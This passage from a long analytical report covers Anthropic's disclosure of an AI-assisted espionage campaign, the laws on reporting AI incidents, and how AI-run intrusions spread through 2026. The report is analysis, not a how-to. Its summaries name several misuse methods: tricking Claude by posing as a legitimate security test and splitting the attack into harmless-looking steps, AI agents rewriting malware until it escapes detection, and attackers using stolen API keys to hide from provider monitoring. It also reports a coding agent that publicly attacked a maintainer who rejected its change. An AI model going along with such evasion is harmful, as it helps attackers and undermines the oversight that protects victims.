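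Security firms and government agencies normally include such traces when they describe an intrusion. Murray cites the detailed indicators in a recent publication on Chinese state espionage by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its foreign counterparts. The technology news site The Stack quoted a longer list of missing items from a security specialist who writes as djnn. That list included the tools the group used and the kind of information it stole. The full report described both, but only in broad categories.

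Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research laboratories and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. "It's just not something that we wanted to share with the general public," he told CyberScoop. Graham later said that the recipients included other leading AI developers. Anthropic had also directly notified the affected organisations it knew about, but any victims the group had attacked with other tools, out of Anthropic's sight, would have needed a public list of the indicators.

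Publishing the indicators would have answered only part of the criticism. A network address can help a company find out whether someone broke in, but not whether a person or an AI chose each step of the attack. To test the 80 to 90% figure, outsiders would need a sample of the exchanges between the operators and Claude, including the failures.

A month before Anthropic's announcement, the security firm Volexity published a report on another group with suspected links to China. Unlike Anthropic's report, it included indicators of compromise. But Volexity could not see the group's conversations with an AI. The Stack reports that Volexity inferred the use of language models from the speed and variety of the campaigns and from some nonsensical decisions, and admitted that no single piece of evidence was conclusive. Anthropic could document the use of AI, but readers had to trust its account of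 the attacks.

#### Familiar techniques

Graham told Congress that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new attack techniques, and nobody disputes this. The disagreement is about what follows from it. Beaumont thought the practical impact on defenders "should likely be zero", because existing security systems can already detect the tools. Anthropic, by contrast, concluded that if a group can go this far with ordinary tools, many others may soon be able to do the same.

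Beaumont is right about well-defended organisations, since a security system that recognises a tool will do so whoever is running it. But many organisations are poorly defended. Daniel Card, another security researcher, who dismissed the report as "marketing guff", complained that most organisations could not get people to use decent passwords or install updates, and that attackers already got in with simple scripts. Card meant this as a reason not to worry about AI, but it could equally be a reason to worry, because cheaper labour from AI lets attackers try more of these organisations.

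In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, called the attacks themselves "trivial and not scary" and thought the newsworthy part was that AI had largely coordinated them.

#### Could Claude have done this?

Some critics doubted the model was capable of what Anthropic described. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, asked why attackers should get 90% of what they wanted from AI when everyone else had to put up with flattery, refusals and invented answers. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, told Live Science that the 90% figure was hard to accept and that existing scripts could have saved similar effort. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found much of the story plausible,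 including the invented findings and the small share of targets the group compromised, but thought it was probably overstated.

The evidence available at the time was mixed on whether AI could carry out cyberattacks largely on its own. The Record's *Chinese state hackers used Anthropic AI systems in dozens of attacks* cited a study from earlier in 2025, by Anthropic and scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, in which virtually none of the popular language models could attack a network of several computers on their own. But CyberScoop noted that researchers at New York University had built a system much like GTG-1002's, which used a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. An AI hacking tool from the start-up XBOW had also reached the top of the rankings on HackerOne, where companies pay for reports of flaws in their software.

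These findings are compatible with Anthropic's account. A model that gets lost when it works alone may do much better inside a program that gives it suitable tools, keeps its notes and brings in a person at difficult moments. If so, the operators' program was an important part of the achievement. That would also partly answer Tentler's question, because most people who find Claude unreliable have not built anything like it.

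#### Promotion and trust

The critics also objected to the report's tone. One security consultant rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. LeCun had a stake in the dispute, because Meta had released models that anyone could download.

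The Stack gave another reason for distrust. In a 2024 post, Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's head of security, claimed that one of the company's models could find complex security flaws in source code when given very simple instructions. The researcher Sean Heelan showed that the model appeared to have invented both the flaw and the fix in Clinton's example. Clinton responded that the post was for a broad, non-expert audience.

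That history and the correction about requests per second are good reasons to be careful with Anthropic's numbers, but much weaker reasons to think the company made up the campaign. Anthropic admitted that its safeguards had failed, that most of the attacks had been unsuccessful, and that its model had repeatedly made mistakes. It had also told victims and authorities, who could have contradicted it.

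Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, took a position between Anthropic and its harshest critics. Easterly credited the company for disclosing the attacks, but listed what the public still did not know, including how often people had to intervene, where the model made things up, and how reliable its work was. "We still don't know which tasks were truly accelerated by AI," Easterly wrote, as opposed to those that ordinary tools could have done just as well. Easterly seems to have accepted that the campaign happened, but questioned how much AI contributed to it.

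The two sides were closer than the headlines suggested. Anthropic had not called the attack fully automatic because, as Klein told CyberScoop, "You still need a human operator." Mitrokotsa called it a hybrid under human direction. The House Committee on Homeland Security described it as "AI-assisted, partially autonomous" in *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025).

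### Who was behind it

Anthropic's report stated that the group worked for the Chinese state, but gave no reasons. Klein and Graham later said that the group had hidden its activity behind a sophisticated network, which provided technical evidence of its origin, and that its infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers. The group's targets fitted the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators also worked from roughly nine to six, China time, took lunch breaks and weekends off, and were inactive on a Chinese holiday.

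The working hours are probably the weakest of these clues, because several other places share China's time zone and a careful impostor could keep the same hours. The technical overlaps would be stronger evidence, but Anthropic has not published them, and Klein told CyberScoop that he could not reveal everything that pointed to China.

Some observers found the choice of Claude odd. The Grugq, a well-known security researcher, asked why Chinese hackers needed an American model if China was doing so well in AI. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a state group would do better to build something in-house, where no American company could watch, and suggested that the hackers had wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. But the group had gone to great lengths to hide its work, which counts against her suggestion. Graham offered a simpler explanation, that the hackers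 probably picked Claude because it was good at programming and at working independently.

China rejected the accusation. When a Bloomberg reporter asked about it at a press briefing the day after Anthropic's announcement, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said that he was not familiar with the specifics, that the accusation was groundless and unsupported by evidence, and that China opposes hacking and fights it in accordance with the law (transcript by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025*, 2025). China's embassy in Washington told The Wall Street Journal that tracing cyberattacks is complex, and accused the United States of using cybersecurity to "smear and slander" China.

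A government would probably issue such a denial whether or not it was responsible, so the denial is weak evidence either way. Lin did have a point about the lack of public evidence. Anthropic also has a stake in the answer, because Graham used the campaign in Congress to argue for keeping advanced computer chips from China. Victims and intelligence services may be able to judge the attribution better, but they have not shared what they know. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic described the operation slightly more cautiously, as "a suspected state-sponsored campaign".

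### What later evidence settled

Later events have shown that AI agents can do this sort of work, which had been in doubt. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without anyone directing them to, and both companies confirmed it. According to *Synthetic APTs* (2026), an AI attacker facing no defenders took full control of two simulated networks, a business network in about 4 hours and a much harder military-grade one in about 48. The same paper cites Google's finding that hackers have moved from using AI to save time to using AI-enabled malware in real operations.

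Anthropic's next large threat report, from September 2026, also suggests that GTG-1002 was not an isolated case. The company reported that the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. For several of the newer cases it published indicators of compromise, the kind of evidence Beaumont and others had requested without success in 2025. Microsoft had already described the method that a Russian group used in one of those cases to steal data and deliver malware through hotel networks.

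The later cases make Anthropic's November 2025 account easier to believe, but they can't confirm its details. Even if agents could run intrusions in the summer of 2026, the weaker models available in September 2025 may not have been as capable. The later cases also can't show whether Claude did 90% of the work for GTG-1002 or 50%.

Anthropic is still the only source for the details, including the number of targets and successful break-ins, the times in the two examples, the frequency of Claude's mistakes and the grounds for blaming China. Graham's testimony added useful information about how the company detected the group and why it suspected China, but Graham works for Anthropic.

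Other publications have since repeated Anthropic's account, which can make it look better confirmed than it is. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on export controls for AI, asserts that the campaign "marked a qualitative change" and cites Anthropic's report. MITRE ATT&CK, the public catalogue of attackers' methods, now has an entry for the campaign. The entry attributes the operation to a "likely China nexus" group and lists more than 20 techniques, all sourced to Anthropic.

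## The first official responses, November 2025 to mid-2026

Thirteen days after Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign, three Republican chairmen in the US House of Representatives asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, by letter to testify at a joint hearing on 17 December 2025. Andrew Garbarino led the Homeland Security Committee, and Andy Ogles and Josh Brecheen led two of its subcommittees. They sent similar letters to Google and to Quantum XChange, which sells encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

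In the letter to Amodei, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) described AI agents as an "operational force multiplier" for hackers who work for governments. The committee had little independent evidence. Of the letter's 12 footnotes, 11 cite Anthropic's report, and the other cites The Wall Street Journal's story about the campaign. The press release that accompanied the letters wrongly described the campaign as an attack "against the U.S. company", and at the hearing Anthropic's witness had to explain that nobody had broken into Anthropic.

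### The hearing of 17 December 2025

That witness was Logan Graham. The others were Royal Hansen, a vice president for security at Google; Eddy Zervigon, the head of Quantum XChange; and Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor.

Graham wanted three things done immediately. The first was more government testing of new models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already tested Anthropic's models before release under a voluntary agreement, and Graham wanted Congress to give the center a permanent basis in law. The second was better channels for AI companies and the government to warn each other about misuse, and the third was for the industry to give defenders AI tools. Graham also urged Congress to keep advanced computer chips from China.

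Hansen asked the government for less. Hansen mainly argued that defenders outnumber attackers but have been slow to use AI. Google had built one AI tool that finds unknown software flaws and another that repairs them. Hansen also wanted organisations to replace the old systems that make such flaws so common. Hansen supported renewing a 2015 law, due to expire on 30 January 2026, that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats.

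Eight members asked questions, four from each party. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security's transcript, none of them challenged Anthropic's evidence for blaming China or its claim that AI had done 80 to 90% of the work, although security researchers had been arguing about the report for a month.

Seth Magaziner, a Democrat, pressed Graham hardest on safeguards. He asked why Anthropic had taken about two weeks to notice the attack, and thought that a request to find weaknesses in a network should be flagged instantly. Graham answered that the hackers had hidden their location, split the attack into harmless-looking pieces, and told Claude it was a legitimate security test. An instant flag would also stop many honest security testers, who make the same kind of request every day.

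Magaziner then asked what regulation would guarantee adequate guardrails in commercial AI products. Hansen described a voluntary security framework that Google had published, and Magaziner's time ran out. LaMonica McIver, another Democrat, asked about the risks of leaving AI unregulated, given a new executive order from President Trump against state AI rules that the administration considered burdensome. Coates favoured clear rules and transparency, but warned that different rules in every state could slow American companies down.

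#### A warning about China

Members of both parties treated the campaign mainly as part of the rivalry with China. Magaziner called it the first known AI-powered cyberattack "against our country", which went further than the evidence. In written testimony, Graham described the targets as foreign governments and global companies, some of which may have been American.

Magaziner and Shri Thanedar, also a Democrat, used the hacking campaign to attack Trump's decision to let the chip maker Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. Graham gave them the argument that an American company could catch the Chinese hackers because they had used an American model, but if China had equally good models, "We simply won't see the attacks coming." Anthropic found the hackers through its own monitoring, which supports the first half of this argument. The campaign is weaker evidence that chip controls would preserve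 the advantage for long. Graham also warned in his testimony that many existing models could soon be able to carry out such an attack.

Nobody proposed slowing the development of AI. Ogles opened by saying the hearing was "not about slowing innovation", and Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, argued that if the United States slowed down, everyone else would keep going. Ogles called the campaign a "wake-up call" about falling behind China and leaving American networks undefended, and wondered whether people would later ask if Congress had heeded the warning. This fits the worry in *Warning shots for AI existential risk* that an incident may increase demand for AI in defence instead of caution about building it.

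No one used the word "misalignment". Graham came closest near the end, describing a fear that AI would one day act in ways too complex for even the most capable people to follow. This could have led to a discussion of whether people could still control such models, but Graham instead proposed giving defenders better models.

Coates gave a more concrete example but did not present it as misalignment. The security firm CrowdStrike had found that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek wrote less secure code when a request mentioned Tibet or other subjects the Chinese Communist Party dislikes. Coates acknowledged that this might be an accident of the training data. If so, neither DeepSeek nor its users wanted the flaws, and this would be a case of misalignment. Coates used the example to argue that software companies should disclose which AI models they rely on and where those models come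 from.

### Rules for reporting incidents

Graham's proposal for sharing information relied largely on cooperation, while California, New York and the European Union were making some reports compulsory. Lawmakers had begun work on all three sets of rules before they knew about the campaign, so none was a response to it.

California's governor approved the first American law of this kind on 29 September 2025, while the campaign was still secret. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers "frontier" models, which developers train with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

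- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (its parameters), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight". Under that wording, a cyberattack that people closely direct does not count, even if it causes several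 billion dollars of damage.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, ended up close to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the original bill too vague and proposed replacing it with California's text almost word for word, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislators won a few stricter provisions in return. The final law kept a 72-hour deadline for reports but dropped outside audits and whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The state's Department of Financial Services will write and enforce the detailed rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

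The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The definition covers serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary Code of Practice gives companies one way to comply and sets reporting deadlines based on an incident's severity. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

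| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse a company must report | Help with a weapon, or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, that reaches the catastrophic threshold | Much as in California | Any that leads to one of the listed serious harms |
| Misalignment a company must report | Loss of control that injures someone; deception of the developer, even without harm | Much as in California | Any that leads to one of the listed serious harms |
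| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| First report due | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours after the company determines that an incident occurred | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

California's law treats misuse and misalignment differently. A company that catches its model deceiving it may have to tell the state even if nobody was hurt, but the law does not require it to report a customer it catches getting real help with a biological weapon unless the harm occurs. If the company sees an imminent danger, it may well go to the police anyway. The deception rule also has a gap, because it excludes tests designed to bring out deception, which is where developers often discover it.

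New York's deadline is nominally much shorter than California's, but the difference may be smaller in practice because the two start at different points. New York's runs from when a company determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, as quoted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), while California's runs from discovery. A company that takes three weeks to work out what happened might therefore miss California's deadline and still meet New York's.

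European reports should be the most informative. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) says they must describe the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause, with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. These reports would include much of what critics felt was missing from Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign, though they would go to a regulator.

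California also keeps its reports out of the public record. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary that does not name companies. Confidential reports may change what officials believe about a danger, but they are unlikely to have the political effect of a public disclosure.

### Would the espionage campaign have required a report?

The campaign took place before SB 53 came into force, but even under the law, Anthropic would almost certainly not have had to report it. Nobody stole Claude's weights, and there is no public evidence that anyone was hurt. The hackers did deceive Claude, but the law is concerned with models that deceive their developers. Claude also invented some results, but it gave them to the hackers, and there is no sign that it was trying to get around Anthropic's controls.

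That leaves the catastrophic threshold. Stolen data can count as property under the law, so the victims' losses are relevant, but nothing published suggests losses near $1 billion. The August 2025 extortion case gives a sense of the scale. If all 17 targets had paid the usual maximum demand, the total would have been:

17 × $500,000 = $8.5 million

This is less than 1% of the threshold.

Human decisions in the campaign would also matter. Anthropic said that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points and authorised the break-ins. That is probably enough meaningful oversight to put the campaign outside the definition, whatever the damage. The dispute over how much the operators controlled would become a legal question, and a company could avoid reporting by emphasising the human role, the opposite of what Anthropic did in its announcement.

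The answer in New York would probably be the same, because the amended law follows California's so closely.

Of the three sets of rules, only Europe's might have required a report. They have no threshold of 50 people or $1 billion, and the theft of personal data could breach European law on fundamental rights. If one of the handful of victims was a European organisation that lost such data, Anthropic would have had a good reason to report. But the public does not know where the victims were or exactly what they lost. The duty also depends on when Anthropic released the model, because in August 2025 it applied only to new models. Even a clear failure to report would have had few consequences at the time. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that the Commission could not take enforcement action for another year.

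Anthropic warned victims and authorities and published its account. Another company could have kept the same events from the public without breaking any reporting rule in California.

### A test on ten incidents

In the spring of 2026, governance researchers Gomez, Harré and colleagues examined whether such rules would catch the incidents they exist for. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, they designed their own procedure for deciding when an incident needs an international response and applied it to ten cases. The procedure gives each case one of three outcomes: "escalate" (countries should coordinate), "alert" (they should share information or offer support) or "discard" (no international response).

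The procedure has eight criteria, which assessors apply in order. They first ask whether AI was a cause of the incident, and then whether existing rules exclude that kind of incident, as they may for military uses. Under the third criterion, three kinds of event go straight to "escalate", even if no one has been harmed: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control. The idea comes from global health rules, which require countries to report even a single case of smallpox. The remaining criteria cover links to earlier incidents, the type and severity of harm, spread across borders, irreversible damage, and near misses.

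Gomez and colleagues classified five incidents as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". The espionage campaign went straight to "escalate" at the third criterion, although none of the conditions listed there clearly describes it. The hackers got no help with weapons of that kind and stole no model weights. Gomez and colleagues may have counted the hackers' evasion of Anthropic's safeguards as a loss of developer control. But Claude was still following its users' instructions, so that interpretation would put misuse and misalignment in the same category.

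The most troubling result concerns an alleged plot in India to use ricin, a deadly poison from castor beans. The authorities stopped the plot, but nobody confirmed that AI played any part, and the accused already knew some toxicology. The case therefore failed the first criterion, and the result was "discard".

This is reasonable for counting attacks in which AI made a difference, but less so for handling warnings. If investigators had found that a chatbot gave the suspects real help, the same case would have gone straight to "escalate". A single unknown fact separates the lowest result from the highest, and the criterion for near misses comes too late in the sequence to affect the result. An "alert" while investigators checked the suspects' devices and accounts would have reflected the uncertainty better.

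Gomez and colleagues also discarded a case in which OpenAI's systems had flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. OpenAI allegedly did not tell the authorities. They reasoned that AI had not caused the shooting and was only a possible way of detecting it. Yet if the allegation is true, OpenAI had a warning before people died and did not pass it on, and the procedure includes no response to that kind of failure.

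The one case that resembled misalignment received an "alert". After the volunteer in charge of a software project rejected a programming agent's proposed change, the agent researched the volunteer and attacked them publicly. Nobody has identified the agent's operator or model, so it is hard to rule out that a person told it to retaliate.

#### Gaps in the laws

The paper's main criticism of the American and European rules is that they usually require reports only after harm has occurred. But an AI company sees only its own service and may never learn of the harm. Gomez and colleagues argue that reports should come before harm when there is little time to intervene, the likely damage is severe and irreversible, and nobody can see both the cause and the result. They found only one rule in SB 53 that requires a report before harm, the one about models that deceive their developers.

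California's duty to report theft of model weights is even narrower than the paper suggests. Gomez and colleagues quote a definition under which property damage is enough, but it comes from the law's chapter on whistleblowers. The reporting duty requires death or bodily injury. If spies copied a company's best model and nobody was hurt, this law would not require the company to report the theft to the state.

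The paper also criticises judging each incident separately. European financial firms must add up computer failures that share a cause, but SB 53 refers to "a single incident". A hundred small intrusions that bypassed a model's safeguards in the same way could reveal a serious weakness without any of them requiring a report.

These criticisms depend mostly on the wording of the laws, so they don't need the ten cases as support. The evidence that the proposed procedure works is weaker. Gomez and colleagues chose the incidents and applied their own criteria, and they acknowledge that other assessors might reach different results. Nearly all the cases had already attracted public attention, so they can't be used to estimate how many false alarms the procedure would raise among the thousands of minor incident reports a regulator might receive.

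### Anthropic's June 2026 proposal

At the December hearing, Graham spoke of "light-touch guardrails" that would mainly make companies disclose their safety practices. Six months later, Anthropic (2026) went further in its *Advanced AI Framework*, writing that transparency alone was "not sufficient" and that governments should eventually be able to block models that pose significant catastrophic risks. It left open whether an agency should block them directly or have to go to court.

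The proposal covers biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make any of these worse. Large developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would review it. Anthropic also asked Congress not to override state laws unless it passed a federal law at least as strong as the framework's strictest proposals.

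Anthropic largely copied California's definition of an incident and its 15-day reporting deadline, but would close one gap by requiring companies to report any theft of a covered model's weights, even if nobody was hurt. The 15 days would also start as soon as a company had good reason to believe an incident had happened, which leaves less room for a slow investigation.

Even so, Anthropic's own proposal would not have required it to report the espionage campaign. The hackers stole no model weights, the known harm was far below the catastrophic level, and Claude did not deceive Anthropic. The framework separately addresses this kind of misuse by proposing a government unit that would combine companies' records of misuse with intelligence and evidence from victims, and legal protection for companies that share what they find. This resembles what Graham asked for in December, and companies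 would still decide which cases of misuse to pass on.

Anthropic's plans for misalignment were less developed. Developers would have to test for loss of control and report any that injured someone. But the framework has several pages of measures to help society withstand biological and cyber attacks, and only a short passage on AI systems that escape control. There, Anthropic mentions ways to detect such systems and shut them down, and says the subject needs "much more active work".

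## How AI-run intrusion spread, December 2025 to November 2026

In December 2025, an unidentified hacker began using Claude to break into Mexican government networks. Gambit Security, an Israeli company, made the case public in February 2026, and Bloomberg reported it the same day. Gambit said the hacker got into nine government agencies. Bloomberg reported that the hacker stole about 150 gigabytes of data, including documents connected with 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so 195 million can't be the number of victims.

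The hacker wrote to Claude in Spanish and also consulted ChatGPT. Claude objected at first but then complied, producing thousands of reports that specified which systems to attack next.

In this campaign, unlike GTG-1002's, a company outside Anthropic, Gambit, found the hacker's conversations with Claude and could read what the hacker asked for and what the model did. Anthropic confirmed that it had investigated and banned the accounts. The damage is less certain, because Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access and the state of Jalisco denied any breach of its systems.

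### Spies, criminals and a lone activist

The cyber cases in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report show that various kinds of attacker had begun to work as GTG-1002 had, with people choosing the targets and AI agents doing much of the work that followed. The report covers the same months as the Mexican case but does not include it.

One of them was GTG-20006, a Russian-speaking espionage group. Anthropic said its findings fit public reports that link the group to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that the American and British governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, including ministries, embassies, think tanks and arms makers, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system, which it spent several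 days taking apart. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

The group used AI at every stage, from drawing up lists of targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When a security product detected one of the group's malicious programs, AI agents rewrote the program until it evaded detection. People decided whom to attack, and otherwise mostly adjusted the agents' instructions. Defenders have long relied on spies having to build new tools once their old ones are identified. Anthropic argued that, "at least in theory", easy rewriting could shift that burden back onto the defenders.

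The same report describes criminals whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-50014 and suspects of being affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing companies' data and threatening to publish it. One of them broke into an online software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In about 34 hours, the operation also collected sign-in credentials for more than 40 companies. According to Anthropic, AI agents did nearly all of this work. A similar break-in at another software supplier reached the data of thousands of customer organisations.

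The criminals took more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, from a technology provider. They also reached one airline's systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. They claimed they could control the home electric-car chargers of an energy company's customers. Extortionists have reason to exaggerate, and Anthropic reported this only as the criminals' claim.

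The operators often gave the AI a general goal, such as retrieving data from a broad set of targets, and let it work out the details. Many may not have understood the systems they were stealing from. In one theft from a software company, the AI went from first access to bulk copying of data within hours. Unlike GTG-1002's operators, who had approved each break-in, these criminals seem to have been content to see the results.

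Some of them also ran their attacks on AI that their victims paid for. A company that builds Claude into its own products has a secret key, which Anthropic uses to identify and bill it. The criminals stole such keys from their victims and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. AI providers are better placed than anyone else to see misuse, but stolen keys make this harder because the attacker looks at first like a paying customer. Demand for stolen keys seems to be growing. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* reports a finding by Google that prices for stolen AI access more than doubled in 2026.

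A French-speaking activist, working alone, ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The activist targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics, including parties, media and think tanks, and got inside at least 14, or one in three. GTG-1002, a suspected state group, had got inside about one in eight of its targets the year before. This does not prove that attackers had become more skilful, because the targets were different and Anthropic had interrupted GTG-1002 within weeks. But one person had targeted more organisations than the suspected state group had.

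Anthropic's report also describes a Chinese-speaking team, including two undergraduates, that targeted about 50 organisations and had 13 agents collecting public documents on a schedule without supervision. In another case, a Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days in a failed attempt to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released.

Anthropic cautioned that people still made the decisions that mattered most to them, such as whom to attack and how to make money from it. It also noted that a person directed every step in several of the operations behind the most serious break-ins, so the degree of automation is a poor guide to the harm. Because these cases were selected for being notable, they are good evidence that a lone activist can now work this way, but almost no evidence of how many activists do.

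### Google's reports

Google can observe people who misuse its Gemini models, and its subsidiary Mandiant investigates break-ins for victims, whichever AI the attackers used. Google expressed steadily more alarm in its quarterly reports during 2026.

In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers getting "productivity gains" from AI when they researched targets, deceived people or wrote malware. Microsoft had reported something similar two years earlier. In May, Google described attackers using AI on an industrial scale and reported the first attack program it believed somebody had developed with AI to exploit a previously unknown flaw.

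The September edition from Google Threat Intelligence Group, subtitled "From Prompting to Autonomy", described a criminal who took less than six hours to build and launch a large credential-theft operation using a team of AI agents, according to CyberInsider. It also described a Chinese group that was experimenting with an automated system for breaking into networks and working inside them, according to SecurityWeek.

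On 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group announced that the threat had crossed "a significant threshold". Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reported that Google's analysts believed they had found the first attack that AI ran with no person involved at any stage. The attackers' system watched for repairs to widely used software, worked out which flaw each repair fixed, and attacked computers that were still vulnerable. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education.

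"No person involved" needs some qualification, because somebody had to build the system, connect it to AI models and switch it on. Mancini (2026), in *Google*, reported that the company had placed the threat at "Stage 5", in which AI carries out several stages of an attack and at least one human operator takes part. The two descriptions are compatible if the operator started the system and then left it alone. A person no longer approved each break-in, as one had in GTG-1002's campaign.

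Google called the attackers Russian-speaking but did not name a group or a country. It based this on Russian comments in the code, including a note to the user about where to enter the keys for AI services. The comments are weak evidence of who carried out the attack, because the note suggests that the programmer expected somebody else to run the software, and that person may have spoken a different language or lived in a different country.

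Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that a Chinese-speaking hacker used an AI agent to search for targets and start attacks without human intervention. But the only attacks with a confirmed effect were the ones the hacker carried out by hand.

On 21 October the developers of PHP, a programming language that many websites use, fixed two flaws. Within days, hundreds of programs appeared that supposedly exploited them. Google judged that most of these programs did not work and that AI had probably written them.

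Google also counted 22 previously unknown flaws that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in 2026 and an average of eight per month in 2025. The increase is consistent with AI finding flaws faster. But Google counted flaws rather than AI attacks, and the count would also rise if defenders got better at noticing these flaws.

Like Anthropic, Google has something to sell. Mancini quotes John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat group, saying that defenders will have to "embrace agentic defense", and the same announcement promoted Google's own product for this. Hultquist also said that the attacks did not rely on groundbreaking methods, which suggests that the aim was not only to frighten customers.

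### ARTEX

Klein had said that the hardest part of GTG-1002's operation was writing the program that ran Claude. By the summer of 2026 attackers could skip that part. In July a Chinese security engineer published ARTEX, a free framework that lets AI agents run most stages of a network intrusion. The engineer said it was for authorised security tests. Criminals and spies were using it by August, according to an FBI alert published on 13 November, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026).

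A user of ARTEX states a goal in ordinary language, and the agents do most of the remaining work. The FBI thought this let people with little technical skill attack several targets at once. Some intrusions took under three hours from choosing a target to gaining administrator-level access. The victims included banks, governments, hospitals, energy companies and chip makers in many countries. In South Korea, attackers took personal information about roughly 67,000 people from financial institutions.

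ARTEX has no built-in AI model, so users connect it to one of their choice. The FBI found that Chinese models were the most common choice because they were capable, fairly cheap and had no visible safeguards against this use. Anthropic could stop GTG-1002 by closing its accounts, but no one can stop ARTEX that way, because a user banned by one provider can switch to another or to an open-weight model, which needs no provider.

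The alert also discusses an attack on customers of a backup service from the software company ConnectWise. In the FBI's document, the attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customer organisations, but in the text that Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduced on 19 November, it led to "attempted sign-ins" at the same number. If the second wording is right, some or all of those organisations may have kept the attackers out.

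The FBI alert partly passed on findings from outside the bureau, which it cites, as Greig (2026) notes in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*. Google and Mandiant had published advice two weeks earlier in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026). Agreement between the FBI and the security industry is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if each had investigated separately.

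#### After the developer withdrew it

On 8 October the developer removed ARTEX from GitHub, the site where programmers share code, and denied responsibility for crimes that others had committed with it. By then people had made copies. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) describes a count of ARTEX control panels that were visible on the open internet between 1 June and 24 November. Researchers found 8,427, most of which first appeared after the removal:

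7,596 ÷ 8,427 ≈ 90%

In August fewer than ten new panels had appeared each week. After the removal the figure was between 900 and 1,300.

These numbers are good evidence that withdrawing the original did not stop the spread, but much weaker evidence about attacks. Panels are counted by network address, so one that moves is counted twice, and many belong to researchers and security testers. Half of the panels were reachable for eight days or less, which suggests that many people were only trying the software out. The publicity that followed the first attacks must have attracted defenders as well as criminals. The article also links to Intezer, a security company with an interest in the subject.

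### The attack on the European Commission

The best-known victim was the European Commission, the European Union's executive. It noticed the first signs of an attack on 22 October and confirmed the attack on 19 November, after POLITICO reported it. The attack reportedly disrupted the Commission's personnel systems for more than ten days, affecting payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation (Martin 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*).

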